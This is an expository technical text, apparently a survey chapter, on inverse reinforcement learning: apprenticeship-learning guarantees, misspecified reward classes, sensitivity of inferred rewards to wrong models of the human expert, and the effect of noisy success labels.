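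$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{p}$$

demonstrations are enough, where $p$ is the acceptable probability of failure. For the arm, with $p = 0.05$, about 1,750 demonstrations guarantee a return within 10 points of the expert's, and a margin of 1 point takes about 175,000. These numbers are sufficient rather than necessary, but the guarantee for a realistic number of demonstrations is clearly weak.

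### The same idea as a game

In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, turned the problem into a game between two players. One player chooses a policy, and the other chooses a reward from the class $\mathcal{R}$ to make that policy look as bad as possible next to the expert:

$$\min_\pi \max_{r\in\mathcal{R}} \big[G_r(\pi_E) - G_r(\pi)\big]$$

If the inner maximum for a policy is at most $\varepsilon$, the policy falls short of the expert by at most $\varepsilon$ under every reward in the class. GAIL uses a version of this game in which the reward player is a classifier.

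If policies can be mixed, the policy player can do at least as well as the expert, whatever the reward. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the outcome is the same if the policy player moves second. A player who moves second knows the reward and can choose an optimal policy for it, which no expert can outperform.

Syed and Schapire's algorithm begins with equal weights on all $k$ features. In each round it trains a policy on the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which the policy lags behind the expert. It returns an even mixture of all the policies it trained. The number of rounds it needs grows with $\ln k$, while Abbeel and Ng's bound grows with $k \ln k$.

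In the arm example, the weights eventually hover around 4/7 for carrying and 3/7 for keeping clear. At those weights, hanging back, rushing and the expert's behaviour all have the same value, 54.3. If the weight on carrying rises further, the learner rushes and scores lower than the expert on keeping clear, so the next update lowers the weight on carrying. The mixture's features approach the expert's even though the weights never approach their true values of 0.2 and 0.8.

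A learner that matches the expert also inherits the expert's faults. Syed and Schapire point out that under Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, the learner does almost as well as the expert "but also almost as badly". Syed and Schapire's game can do better when the designer knows which features are good and which are bad. Suppose the arm can also learn to reach around the person, which scores 65 on carrying and 70 on keeping clear, better than the expert on both. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, starting from hanging back, would still train the arm to rush, match the expert with the same even mixture, and stop. If the reward player in the game may use only nonnegative weights that add up to 1, the solution is to reach around in 14 runs out of 15 and hang back in the other. This mixture scores 62 on carrying and 72 on keeping clear, so it beats the expert by exactly 12 under any such weights.

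Hanging back would have earned 84 under the true weights, but no method could infer that from the demonstrations and the signs of the features. The guarantee is relative to the expert, so it doesn't ensure a good policy when the expert is bad or the best policy when the expert is mediocre.

The match also depends on the training environment, because feature expectations depend on how the world responds to the policy. If the person moves to the other side of the table, the two policies' feature expectations will change, and an even mixture of them may no longer match what the expert would do there. Training a new policy on the last learned reward doesn't solve this, because that reward was only a step in training, not an estimate of the expert's reward.

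### The reward learner's share of the regret

Practical algorithms alternate between the two players, producing rewards $r_1,\dots,r_n$ and policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$. Let $\Delta_r(\pi) = G_r(\pi_E) - G_r(\pi)$ be the amount by which the expert beats $\pi$ under $r$. With $r$ as the true reward, the average shortfall of the policies is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Delta_r(\pi_i) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Delta_{r_i}(\pi_i)}_{\text{policy part}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[\Delta_r(\pi_i) - \Delta_{r_i}(\pi_i)\big]}_{\text{reward part}}$$

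The policy part measures how far each policy fell short of the expert on the reward it was trained on. If reinforcement learning works well, this part is close to zero or negative. The reward part measures how much of the true shortfall did not show up under the learned rewards.

Nobody can compute the reward part, because it contains the true reward. But if the true reward is in the class, the reward part can't exceed its maximum over the class. This maximum is how much more of a gap the reward player could have exposed by using the best single reward in hindsight. Standard algorithms from online learning, the study of repeated decisions against changing data, make its average shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$. For rewards between 0 and 1, a finite class and a task of $H$ steps, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues bound this average by $H\sqrt{\ln|\mathcal{R}|/n}$.

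The calculation depends on the learned rewards only through the gaps they give between the expert and the policies, not through their distance from the true reward. A learned reward can be wrong in every state and add nothing to the reward part if it gives the right gap, and one that exaggerates the gap makes the reward part smaller. Errors can also cancel between rounds. With the weights at 4/7 and 3/7, the arm's learned reward gives no gap between the expert and either learnable policy. Under the true reward, rushing is 26 points worse than the expert and hanging back is 26 points better. The learned reward is therefore off by 26 points for each policy, in opposite directions, and the errors cancel over an even mixture of the two.

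This cancellation protects the mixture, but not necessarily the last policy trained, which for the arm might be the one that rushes. Syed and Schapire note that at least one policy in the mixture must satisfy the guarantee on its own, but identifying it requires some knowledge of the true reward. Abbeel and Ng suggest having a person inspect the candidates, and no more than $k+1$ are needed.

### A true reward outside the class

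Everything so far has assumed that the class contains the true reward. Suppose instead that it contains only an approximation $\bar r$, which differs from the true reward by at most $\delta$ at every state and action. If the policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the expert under every reward in the class, then

$$G_r(\pi_E) - G_r(\pi) = \Delta_{\bar r}(\pi) + \sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_{\pi_E}-\rho_\pi\big)(r-\bar r) \;\le\; \varepsilon + \delta\,\|\rho_{\pi_E}-\rho_\pi\|_1 \;\le\; \varepsilon + \frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

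The last step holds because each occupancy measure sums to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Syed and Schapire's theorem includes the same term, $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$. Abbeel and Ng describe the loss as a graceful degradation, which is fair when $\delta$ is small. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 lowers the return by at most 2 points out of 100, but an error of 0.5 could lower it by all 100. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) says that the guarantee of doing no worse than the expert does not hold outside the class. Both descriptions are right, since the exact guarantee fails as soon as $\delta$ is above zero and a weaker one replaces it.

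The middle expression in the bound is more informative than the final one because it shows that a feature missing from the class does harm only to the extent that the policy's occupancy measure differs from the expert's. If the person next to the arm dislikes sudden movements near their hands, and neither feature records such movements, the mixture that rushes half the time can match the expert on both features and still be much worse. A policy that took the same actions in the same states as often as the expert would lose nothing, no matter how many features the designer had left out.

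A larger class $\mathcal{R}$ makes $\delta$ smaller but needs more demonstrations. If $\mathcal{R}$ includes every bounded reward, a policy can match the expert on all of them only by reproducing the expert's whole occupancy measure. The demonstrations must then determine that measure accurately, whereas with two features they only need to determine two numbers. A larger class also causes problems when the learner can't reproduce the expert's behaviour.

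### An expert the learner cannot copy

A humanoid robot may lack the strength to jump as a person does, or the sense of touch to fit a peg into a hole. In such cases the policy can no longer match the expert under every candidate reward, and some shortfall remains however many demonstrations there are.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues first ask how small this shortfall can be if computation is free. Their algorithm STILE assumes a finite policy class $\Pi$ and known dynamics. For every pair of policies, it finds the function of state and action that best tells the two apart. It then picks the policy whose averages on all these functions come closest to the averages in the demonstrations. With $N$ state-action pairs from the expert and rewards between 0 and 1, its shortfall is, with high probability, at most

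$$\frac{3\eta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{c}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\Pi|}{N}}$$

where $\eta$ is the distance from the expert's behaviour to that of the closest policy in $\Pi$, and $c$ collects constants and logarithmic factors. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two occupancy measures, scaled to probability distributions. More data shrinks the second term but not the first. If the closest policy available differs from the expert by 0.02, and $\gamma = 0.99$, the first term allows a loss of 6 points out of 100. The factor of 3 is the price of choosing by comparison with a sample, since STILE may not pick the closest policy.

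STILE is impractical because it compares every pair of policies, and neural networks represent far too many. A hardness result from Jia and colleagues (2024), which Espinosa-Dice and colleagues adapt, suggests that other algorithms face a similar problem. For tasks of $H$ steps, there are classes of up to $2^H$ policies, with the expert outside the class, in which any algorithm needs a number of queries proportional to the size of the class to find a nearly optimal policy. For 30 steps, the largest of these classes require on the order of a billion queries. The result holds even if the learner knows the true reward and can ask the expert about any state, which is far more help than a set of demonstrations.

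Efficient learning therefore needs a further assumption. The one that Espinosa-Dice and colleagues propose, reward-agnostic policy completeness, concerns how much the learner can improve. For a policy $\pi$ and a reward $r$, the advantage $A_r^\pi(s,a)$ is the gain from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards, compared with following $\pi$ throughout. The completeness error is

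$$\epsilon_\Pi = \max_{\pi\in\Pi,\,r\in\mathcal{R}}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_E}\big[\max_a A_r^\pi(s,a)\big] - \max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_E,\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_r^\pi(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

The completeness error compares the best possible one-step improvement at the expert's states with the best improvement the learner's policies can achieve there. The learner doesn't have to copy the expert's actions. A gripper that can't pinch a cube but can scoop it up might have a small completeness error, as long as no reward in the class gives pinching and scooping very different values.

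With unlimited expert data, the average policy produced by their algorithm GUITAR falls short of the expert by at most

$$H\epsilon_\Pi + H^2\epsilon + H\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{R}|}{n}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error of the policy training and $n$ is the number of rounds. The last term is the reward part from above, and the other two make up the policy part. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues emphasise that the misspecification term grows linearly with the length of the task, not quadratically as compounding errors can. But rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose more than $H$ in the first place. The bound is informative only if $\epsilon_\Pi$ is well below 1 and $\epsilon$ is well below $1/H$. They also acknowledge that the condition ignores whether a policy can recover from its mistakes, which matters a great deal next to a cliff.

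### Where the learner should practise

GUITAR gets its efficiency from resets. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts every attempt from the beginning of the task and may explore for a long time before it finds any reward. Earlier algorithms avoided much of this exploration by resetting the learner to states in the demonstrations. This works well if the learner can reach those states by itself, but a humanoid that can't get into the air gains nothing from practising the second half of a backflip.

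Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that the starting states should instead cover those visited by the best policy the learner can carry out. Nobody knows that policy in advance, but offline data from a robot with the same body as the learner may cover its states better than an expert's demonstrations, even if that robot performed poorly. How much such data helps depends on a coverage factor like the one in the previous section, but measured for the best achievable policy.

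One experiment tested this with a four-legged robot in a simulated maze. The expert walked to the goal through the top corridor and earned a reward of 1.0. A barrier blocked the learner from that route, so its best option was the bottom corridor, which earned 0.9. Three versions of IRL used the same 100,000 state-action pairs from the expert and differed only in where practice began: at the start of the maze, at states from the demonstrations, or at states from a policy that used the bottom corridor. Only the third version solved the maze. In a milder variation, where a limit of 50 steps kept the learner out of the second half of the maze, the third version learned faster than the one that started from the expert's states.

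The results favour broader resets, but the set-up made the task easier. The offline data came from an optimal policy for the learner's own maze, so the learner practised from states along the solution. The reward learner was also given only the robot's horizontal position. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues chose this because the two routes had nothing in common except the start and the goal. A reward learner that also had the vertical position could have penalised the learner for being in the bottom corridor, the only route open to it. When the learner can't copy the expert, a smaller reward class can therefore be better, provided that whoever chooses it knows which differences don't matter and leaves them out.

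In another experiment, the expert and the learner had different bodies. The humanoid learner had a right thigh 50% larger than the expert's and different ranges of motion in its hips and left knee. The four-legged learner had leg segments 38% larger than the expert's. The expert's states were physically impossible for these bodies. The learners improved faster when they started practice from states that a policy with their own body had visited. Behaviour cloning did consistently badly.

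More coverage isn't always better. In a larger maze with no added obstacles, starting from the expert's runs of under 500 steps worked about as well as starting from all of its runs, but starting only from the longer runs failed. When the simulator couldn't place the robot in a chosen state, a cloned policy had to steer it there first. On the humanoid, with only 100 expert state-action pairs, the cloned policy was poor and the resets didn't visibly help.

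### How fast the guarantees improve with data

Recent theory has concentrated on how many demonstrations and how much practice these methods need. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, study an algorithm that doesn't know the dynamics and learns a model of them from its own practice. They split its regret into an error in the reward, which demonstrations reduce, and an error in the model, which practice reduces. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the expert, the algorithm needs on the order of

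$$\frac{\sigma_E^2\,\log|\mathcal{R}|}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{demonstrations} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sigma^2\, d\,\log|\mathcal{P}|}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{practice runs}$$

Here $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance of the expert's return, $\sigma^2$ is a similar variance for the learner, $\mathcal{P}$ is the class of possible dynamics, and $d$ measures how hard that class is to explore. If the total reward of a run is at most 1, neither number grows with the length of the task, except by logarithmic factors. The algorithm needs less data as the task becomes more predictable. The theorem assumes that the classes contain the true reward, the true dynamics and an optimal policy.

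Li, Zhou and Zhang also prove that no method can in general succeed with fewer than $\sigma_E^2/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Foster and colleagues (2024) give a very similar bound for behaviour cloning, which uses the size of the policy class instead of the size of the reward class. On this evidence, learning a reward saves demonstrations when the reward is simpler to describe than the behaviour, but may save none otherwise.

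The case for learning a reward is stronger where errors compound. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the min-max form of IRL with a bonus for randomness, assuming that the learner has access to the dynamics. For every reward in the class, they bound the policy's shortfall by

$$\beta\,\Delta_H + 2\Delta_n$$

where $\beta$ is the weight on the bonus, $\Delta_H$ is the largest difference in randomness between any two policies, and $\Delta_n$ is the largest error, over all rewards in the class, in estimating the expert's return from $n$ demonstrations. The bonus pulls the policy away from the expert, so it adds a cost that more demonstrations don't remove. If the designer reduces $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the whole bound shrinks at that rate for rewards that are linear in a fixed set of features. The bound avoids the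 exponential growth of errors that cloning can suffer on long tasks, as long as the true reward is in the class and $\Delta_n$ stays under control.

Their main theorem uses a stricter standard, which is how much the learner's probability distribution over whole runs differs from the expert's. For linear rewards, the gap between this difference and the smallest one possible within the class shrinks as $1/n$. Earlier analyses of the method's objective gave a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ and a quadratic dependence on the length of the task. The squared error in the weights also falls as $1/n$, provided that different weights always lead to different behaviour, which rules out the ambiguity described at the start. The weights converge to those that best explain the expert within the class. If no reward in the class explains the expert, the policy approaches the best imitation available, which may be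 poor.

Regularisation, which penalises extreme choices by the players, can speed up learning further if the goal itself includes the penalties. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) penalise the policy for straying from a reference policy, which could be a cloned one, and the reward for being large. With $K$ practice runs and $N$ demonstrations, the remaining gap in the penalised game is of order $1/K + 1/N$. Halving it takes about twice as much data, compared with four times as much under a $1/\sqrt{N}$ rate. The proof covers unknown dynamics and experts that act at random, but it assumes fixed penalty strengths and function classes of limited complexity.

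A policy can be close to optimal in the penalised game and still fall short of the expert's true return, because the penalties change which policies are optimal. Zhou and colleagues therefore present their result as compatible with the slower lower bounds for ordinary imitation. They add that the success of cloning rules out any general claim that a learner must practise in the environment.

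## What does a wrong model of the expert do to the inferred reward?

The guarantees for apprenticeship learning compare the learner's behaviour with the expert's, so they hold whatever the expert's reasons were. Inferring the reward itself, perhaps to outdo the expert or to train a different robot, requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the expert's behaviour follows from its reward. No such model fits people exactly, and theorists disagree about how much the mismatch matters.

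### Three standard models of the expert

According to Skalse and Abate, most IRL algorithms use one of three behavioural models. Under the simplest, optimality, the expert always takes an action with the highest value $Q^*(s,a)$, the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on.

A Boltzmann-rational expert makes mistakes, but makes costly ones less often:

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a'))}$$

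The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the expert chooses the better action. If one action is worth 1 more than the only alternative, the expert takes it 73% of the time when $\beta = 1$ and almost always when $\beta = 10$.

A maximum causal entropy expert maximises its return plus a bonus for randomness:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big]$$

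Here $H$ is the entropy of the expert's choice in each state and $\alpha$ is the weight on the bonus. The choice probabilities have the same exponential form as before, but the values now include future bonuses, so the expert favours situations that leave several good options open. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who takes a slow direct train instead of a faster route on which they could miss a connection.

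All three models treat departures from the best action as noise or as a preference for randomness, but people often err in a consistent direction.

### A short-sighted expert

Suppose an operator can drop a red cube into a nearby tray at once, for a reward of 1, or stack it on a blue cube ten steps later, for a reward of $\theta$, whose true value is 2. The operator is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$ but short-sighted, and discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. The operator therefore values the stack at $0.9^{10} \times 2 = 0.70$ and chooses it in 42% of runs.

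The learner is given the tray's value of 1 but assumes a discount factor of 0.99. To fit the 42%, it needs $0.99^{10}\,\hat\theta = 0.70$, which gives $\hat\theta = 0.77$. By this estimate, the operator prefers a cube in the tray to a finished stack. More demonstrations only concentrate the estimate around 0.77.

This reward still works for copying the operator. A Boltzmann-rational policy with $\hat\theta = 0.77$ and a discount factor of 0.99 stacks in 42% of runs, as the operator does. The wrong model distorts the reward, but using the same model to derive a policy from that reward undoes the distortion. Using the reward for anything else causes harm. A policy that maximises it always chooses the tray and earns 1, whereas stacking would have earned 1.81 at a discount factor of 0.99. If someone moves the blue cube within immediate reach, the operator will stack in 73% of runs and the copy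 in only 44%.

### When a nearly right model is good enough

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct model of a person is enough to infer a nearly correct reward. They describe the reward by parameters $\theta$, such as the value of the stack above. The learner picks the value $\tilde\theta$ under which its assumed policy $\tilde\pi$ makes the demonstrations most probable. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance $\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2$ from the true parameters, and the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the assumed policy from the expert's real policy $\pi^*$, which is zero when the two policies are identical.

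Their Theorem 2 shows that even a slightly wrong model of the expert can lead to a badly wrong reward. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model, any set of demonstrations and any limit on divergence from the model, however small, there is an expert who stays within that limit in every state and for every $\theta$, whose most likely actions are exactly the demonstrated ones, and whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. The theorem puts the squared error above half of the largest squared distance between any two parameter values. A quarter is the safer figure, because a learned value in the middle of its range is at most half the range from the truth, which makes the squared error at most a quarter of the squared range.

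In their illustration, an action is a number between 0 and 1. Low actions earn more reward when $\theta$ is near 0, and high actions earn more when it is near 1. The expert has a $\theta$ near 0 and behaves as the learner assumes, except that it greatly overrates a tiny interval around the action 1, which makes those actions a billion times more likely. If the interval is $10^{-15}$ wide, the expert lands in it less than once in a million choices, and the divergence is only about 0.000006. But if the dataset is a single choice from that interval, the learner wrongly infers a $\theta$ near 1.

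This construction is adversarial because it puts the expert's quirk at exactly the actions in the dataset. The demonstrated action has the highest probability density, but the expert would almost never produce that dataset. If the same expert gave many demonstrations, nearly all would be ordinary choices, and the learner would infer a $\theta$ near 0.

Theorem 3 averages over the datasets that the expert would really produce. It assumes that the policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, which means that the curve of $\log \pi(a \mid s;\theta)$ against $\theta$ bends downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least $c$. Then

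$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi^*}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

The divergence on the right-hand side weights each state by how often the expert visits it, so mistakes about states the expert never visits do not add to it. The bound that Hong and colleagues describe as linear is on the squared error, so halving the bound on the error in $\theta$ itself requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

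The printed proof wrongly treats one term as a KL divergence, but with unlimited data the bound follows from a shorter argument. We can score each $\theta$ by the average negative log-probability that the assumed model gives to the expert's actions, so that lower is better. The score of $\theta^*$ exceeds the lowest score that any model could reach by exactly the divergence on the right-hand side of the bound. The score of the best-fitting value $\tilde\theta$ can therefore be lower than that of $\theta^*$ by at most this divergence. Strong log-concavity means that it is lower by at least $c/2$ times the squared distance between $\tilde\theta$ and $\theta^*$, which gives the bound. This argument needs log-concavity only for the assumed model, which a designer can check, and not for a real person's behaviour.

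In the stacking example, if $\theta$ can lie anywhere between 0 and 3, then $c$ is about 0.106 and the divergence is about 0.15. The bound on the squared error is 2.9, and the actual squared error is 1.5.

Log-concavity fails when raising $\theta$ makes an action less attractive and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues' counterexample is a 3-by-3 grid where going up from the centre is best only if $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6. An expert who goes up could have a low $\theta$ or a high one, and a slight error in the model may switch the learner's estimate from one to the other. The theorem also assumes that the true $\theta$ fits the demonstrations better than any other value, so it doesn't account for sampling error or the ambiguity of rewards.

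For some biases, they also bound the divergence itself. If the expert's discount factor is $\gamma^*$ and the learner assumes $\tilde\gamma$, the divergence is at most

$$\frac{2|\mathcal{A}|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. A similar bound covers experts with false beliefs about the dynamics. Both bounds go to zero as the bias does, but they are very loose. With five actions, rewards up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the formula gives 500, which would allow probabilities that differ by a factor of about $e^{500}$.

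### Gridworlds, a lunar lander and ten people

Hong and colleagues tested the theory on three gridworlds of 8 by 4 cells. The expert could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a waypoint worth 1, and had to avoid lava. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. The learner had to infer only the value of the goal, from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. One simulated expert underestimated how often moves go in the wrong direction and set out for the goal too readily. Another was short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. In all three worlds, small divergences gave small errors in the reward, and the errors grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

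The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown was the pad's horizontal position, which was one of 32 candidates. Each dataset had 10,000 observations. The simulated experts either misjudged the power of their thrusters or had not finished learning the game.

To study real human bias, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing a simplified version, trained a behaviour-cloned policy on the recordings, and used that policy as the expert. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's estimate of the pad's position improved as its model of the expert shifted from a near-optimal pilot towards the cloned humans, and a small error in the model never produced a terrible reward.

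The results are encouraging, but these cases are easy. Each has one unknown number, and the learner's model of the task is otherwise exactly right. Every goal an expert could have was among those the learner considered.

Hong and colleagues measured the error in the reward's parameters rather than the performance of a trained policy. They reason that people infer a reward to use it in environments they don't yet know, and in some environments the dynamics turn a small disagreement between rewards into a large loss. Without knowledge of the test environment, they argue, the error in the reward gives no bound on performance. This is a little too strong when the reward changes smoothly with $\theta$. A small parameter error then means a small reward error $\varepsilon$ everywhere, so the loss is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ under any dynamics. But many rewards aren't smooth. In Lunar Lander,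 for example, a small error in the pad's position can make the craft land beside the pad.

### When a nearly right model is not good enough

Skalse and Abate (2024) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They treat the learner's model of the expert as a function $f$ that turns a reward into a policy, while the real expert follows a different function $g$. The learner sees the policy $g(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the expert's true reward, and infers a reward $\hat R$ such that $f(\hat R) = g(R^*)$. The model $f$ is $\varepsilon$-robust to $g$ if, for every $R^*$, every such $\hat R$ is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $R^*$. The definition also requires that $f$ determine the reward to within $\varepsilon$ when the model is right, and that $f$ be able to produce every policy that $g$ can.

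This distance between two rewards ignores shaping and scale. It is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. In the given environment, a small distance guarantees that optimising the wrong reward causes low regret, while a large one means the regret could be high.

By this measure, some mistakes do no harm. A wrong $\beta$ in the Boltzmann-rational model or a wrong $\alpha$ in the maximum causal entropy model only rescales the inferred reward. But these mistakes are harmless only if the learner is free to rescale the reward. In the stacking example the tray's reward is fixed at 1, so a learner with the right discount factor that assumed $\beta = 10$ would infer a $\theta$ of 2.8 instead of 2.

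The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates much more misspecification if the learned reward only has to have the right optimal policies. Skalse and Abate prove in their longer paper that it then works for any expert that, in each state, gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest probability. The optimality model tolerates no misspecification by either standard.

Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model is robust to all small changes in the expert's policy. Suppose an expert chooses once, with $\beta = 1$, between stacking and doing nothing. If stacking is worth 0.001, the expert stacks 50.025% of the time, and if it is worth −0.001, 49.975%. The two experts behave almost identically but have opposite preferences. Excluding small rewards doesn't solve this, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of shaping, which doesn't affect behaviour,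 so the part that does can still be tiny. One would have to set a minimum size for that part, which amounts to assuming that the expert is not nearly indifferent.

Their result on discount factors does not depend on indifference. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the expert's, the model is not $\varepsilon$-robust for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.5, because reward shaping that is harmless at one discount factor can change the best policy at another. Suppose an expert with a discount factor of 0.98 can go to a finish directly or through a middle state. Adding 980 to the reward for entering the middle state and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for leaving it does not change this expert's behaviour, but at a discount factor of 0.99 it makes the detour worse by 10. With suitable changes of this kind, two rewards that produce identical demonstrations can rank policies in nearly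 opposite orders. The learner gets the same data from both, so the reward it infers must be far from at least one of them. If the discount factors are closer together, larger changes to the reward have the same effect.

The same limit of 0.5 applies when the learner is wrong about the dynamics. One of their examples is a grid with a slippery floor, where a move to the right ends up right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each of these outcomes. Another gives −1 for a step straight to the right and 2 for each diagonal. Both rewards have the opposite signs for moves to the left. On the slippery floor, a move to the right earns 1 on average under either reward, so an expert heads right in both cases. On a floor with good grip, where a move to the right always goes straight right, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

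### Why the two results differ

The bounds of Hong and colleagues imply that a small enough error in the discount factor causes only a small error in the reward. Skalse and Abate prove that it can cause a very large one. Both results can be true because they apply to different sets of rewards. In the gridworlds, only the value of the goal is unknown, so no candidate reward can include an extra 980 in one place and −1,000 in the next. Skalse and Abate's theorems allow the true reward to be any function. They acknowledge that the theorems might not apply to a restricted set of rewards, as long as it contains the true one. Their definition is also worst-case, so a single bad pair of rewards counts as a failure even if the learner would do well on almost all others.

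Skalse and Abate also criticise the earlier paper, objecting that the plain distance between two rewards is a poor guide to how differently they rank policies, that real data rarely single out one best-fitting reward, and that log-concavity is an opaque condition. The objection about distance is right in general, but it is weaker for the experiments, where an error in the goal's value or the pad's position is easy to interpret.

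How much a wrong model matters therefore depends mostly on how many rewards the learner chooses among. If there are only a few unknowns and the designer has good reason to trust the set of rewards, a fairly accurate model of the expert may be enough. A neural network that can represent nearly any reward can also represent the pairs in Skalse and Abate's proofs, and the demonstrations then provide no evidence about which reward in a pair is right.

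### Can the learner infer the model too?

Inferring the behavioural model from the demonstrations along with the reward does not solve the problem, because behaviour alone cannot separate the two. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, where they call the behavioural model a planner. A planner $p$ and a reward $R$ explain a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Every possible reward can explain $\pi$ when paired with a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward. Even complete knowledge of what a person would do in every state therefore rules out no reward. Observing the person in more environments can reduce the ordinary ambiguity of rewards, but it need not reduce this one.

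The simplest explanation of a person's behavior may not be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward, and they find absurd explanations that are about as short as any. In one, the person wants nothing and just follows the policy. In another, the person's only wish at each moment is to do what the policy prescribes. A program for any explanation already contains the policy, so a few more lines can turn it into one of these.

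Reversing both the planner and the reward also leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost no length to their description. Someone who stacks cubes may like stacks and plan well, or may hate stacks and choose the actions that best defeat their own preferences.

They also argue that a sensible explanation of human behaviour is more complex than the absurd ones, but this part is a conjecture. They cite the intricate detail of human biases, disagreements between cultures and individuals about what is rational, and the long failure to find a simple account. But the right explanation could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. A similar argument would count against physics, since a "law" that merely lists every event fits the history of the universe perfectly, yet preferring simple laws seems to work well in physics.

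These replies don't rule out the reversed explanation, which is about as simple as the correct one, whatever the correct one is. We can rule it out with the weak assumption that people are better at getting what they want than at getting the opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they can't be derived from observation alone. The standard behavioural models are much stronger assumptions of the same kind.

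It is an open question how many such assumptions a learner needs. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic case in which a few labelled examples are enough. An algorithm told that anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on a person's judgement) is a bias might learn to tell biases from preferences and get the rest from psychology papers and fiction. In the pessimistic case, biases and preferences are so entangled that the algorithm goes wrong wherever it has no labels, and greater intelligence would not help. Armstrong argues that anchoring itself is formally very close to a taste. In a comment on the post, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of, since some biases affect one more than the other.

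Experiments suggest that knowing the expert's bias in advance makes a large difference. Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn biases from demonstrations on similar tasks and, according to Hong and colleagues, found it difficult without such knowledge. In 2021, Chan, Critch and Dragan found that a learner that knows the type of irrationality can infer the reward better from an irrational expert than from an optimal one. An optimal expert chooses the best option whether it is slightly or much better than the others, while mistakes that follow a known pattern can reveal how much better it is.

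## What do noisy labels and flawed demonstrations do to the policy?

Even a learner with the right model of the expert can receive wrong labels or clumsy demonstrations. Purely random errors often do little harm, even in large numbers, but errors that follow a pattern can do much more harm because the policy can learn to exploit the pattern.

### Random errors in a success label

Suppose the true reward $r$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the learner sees only a label $\ell$, which is also 0 or 1. The false-positive rate $a$ is the chance that a failure gets the label 1, and the false-negative rate $b$ is the chance that a success gets the label 0. If the chance of an error depends on nothing else, the expected label is

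$$\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid r] = a(1-r) + (1-b)\,r = a + (1-a-b)\,r$$

With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$, a failure earns 0.2 on average and a success earns 0.9. If every run gets the same number of labels and $a+b$ is below 1, the best policy stays the same, because the noise only adds a constant to the average rewards and shrinks the differences between them. When $a+b$ is exactly 1, the labels carry no information, and above 1, failures earn more than successes on average.

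Like constant offsets in general, the added constant does harm when a policy can prolong an episode. Suppose a robot arm gets a label at every step, with no discounting, and the episode ends when it finishes a stack. Finishing at step 10 earns $9 \times 0.2 + 0.9 = 2.7$ in expected labels and has a true return of 1, while stalling for 100 steps earns 20 in expected labels and has a true return of 0.

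Someone who knows the noise rates can undo the bias by replacing each label with

$$\hat r = \frac{\ell - a}{1-a-b}$$

whose expected value is exactly $r$. In the example, a positive label becomes 1.14 and a negative one −0.29, so finishing earns 1 on average and stalling earns 0. Wang, Liu and Li published a general form of this correction in 2020, for rewards that take any finite number of values.

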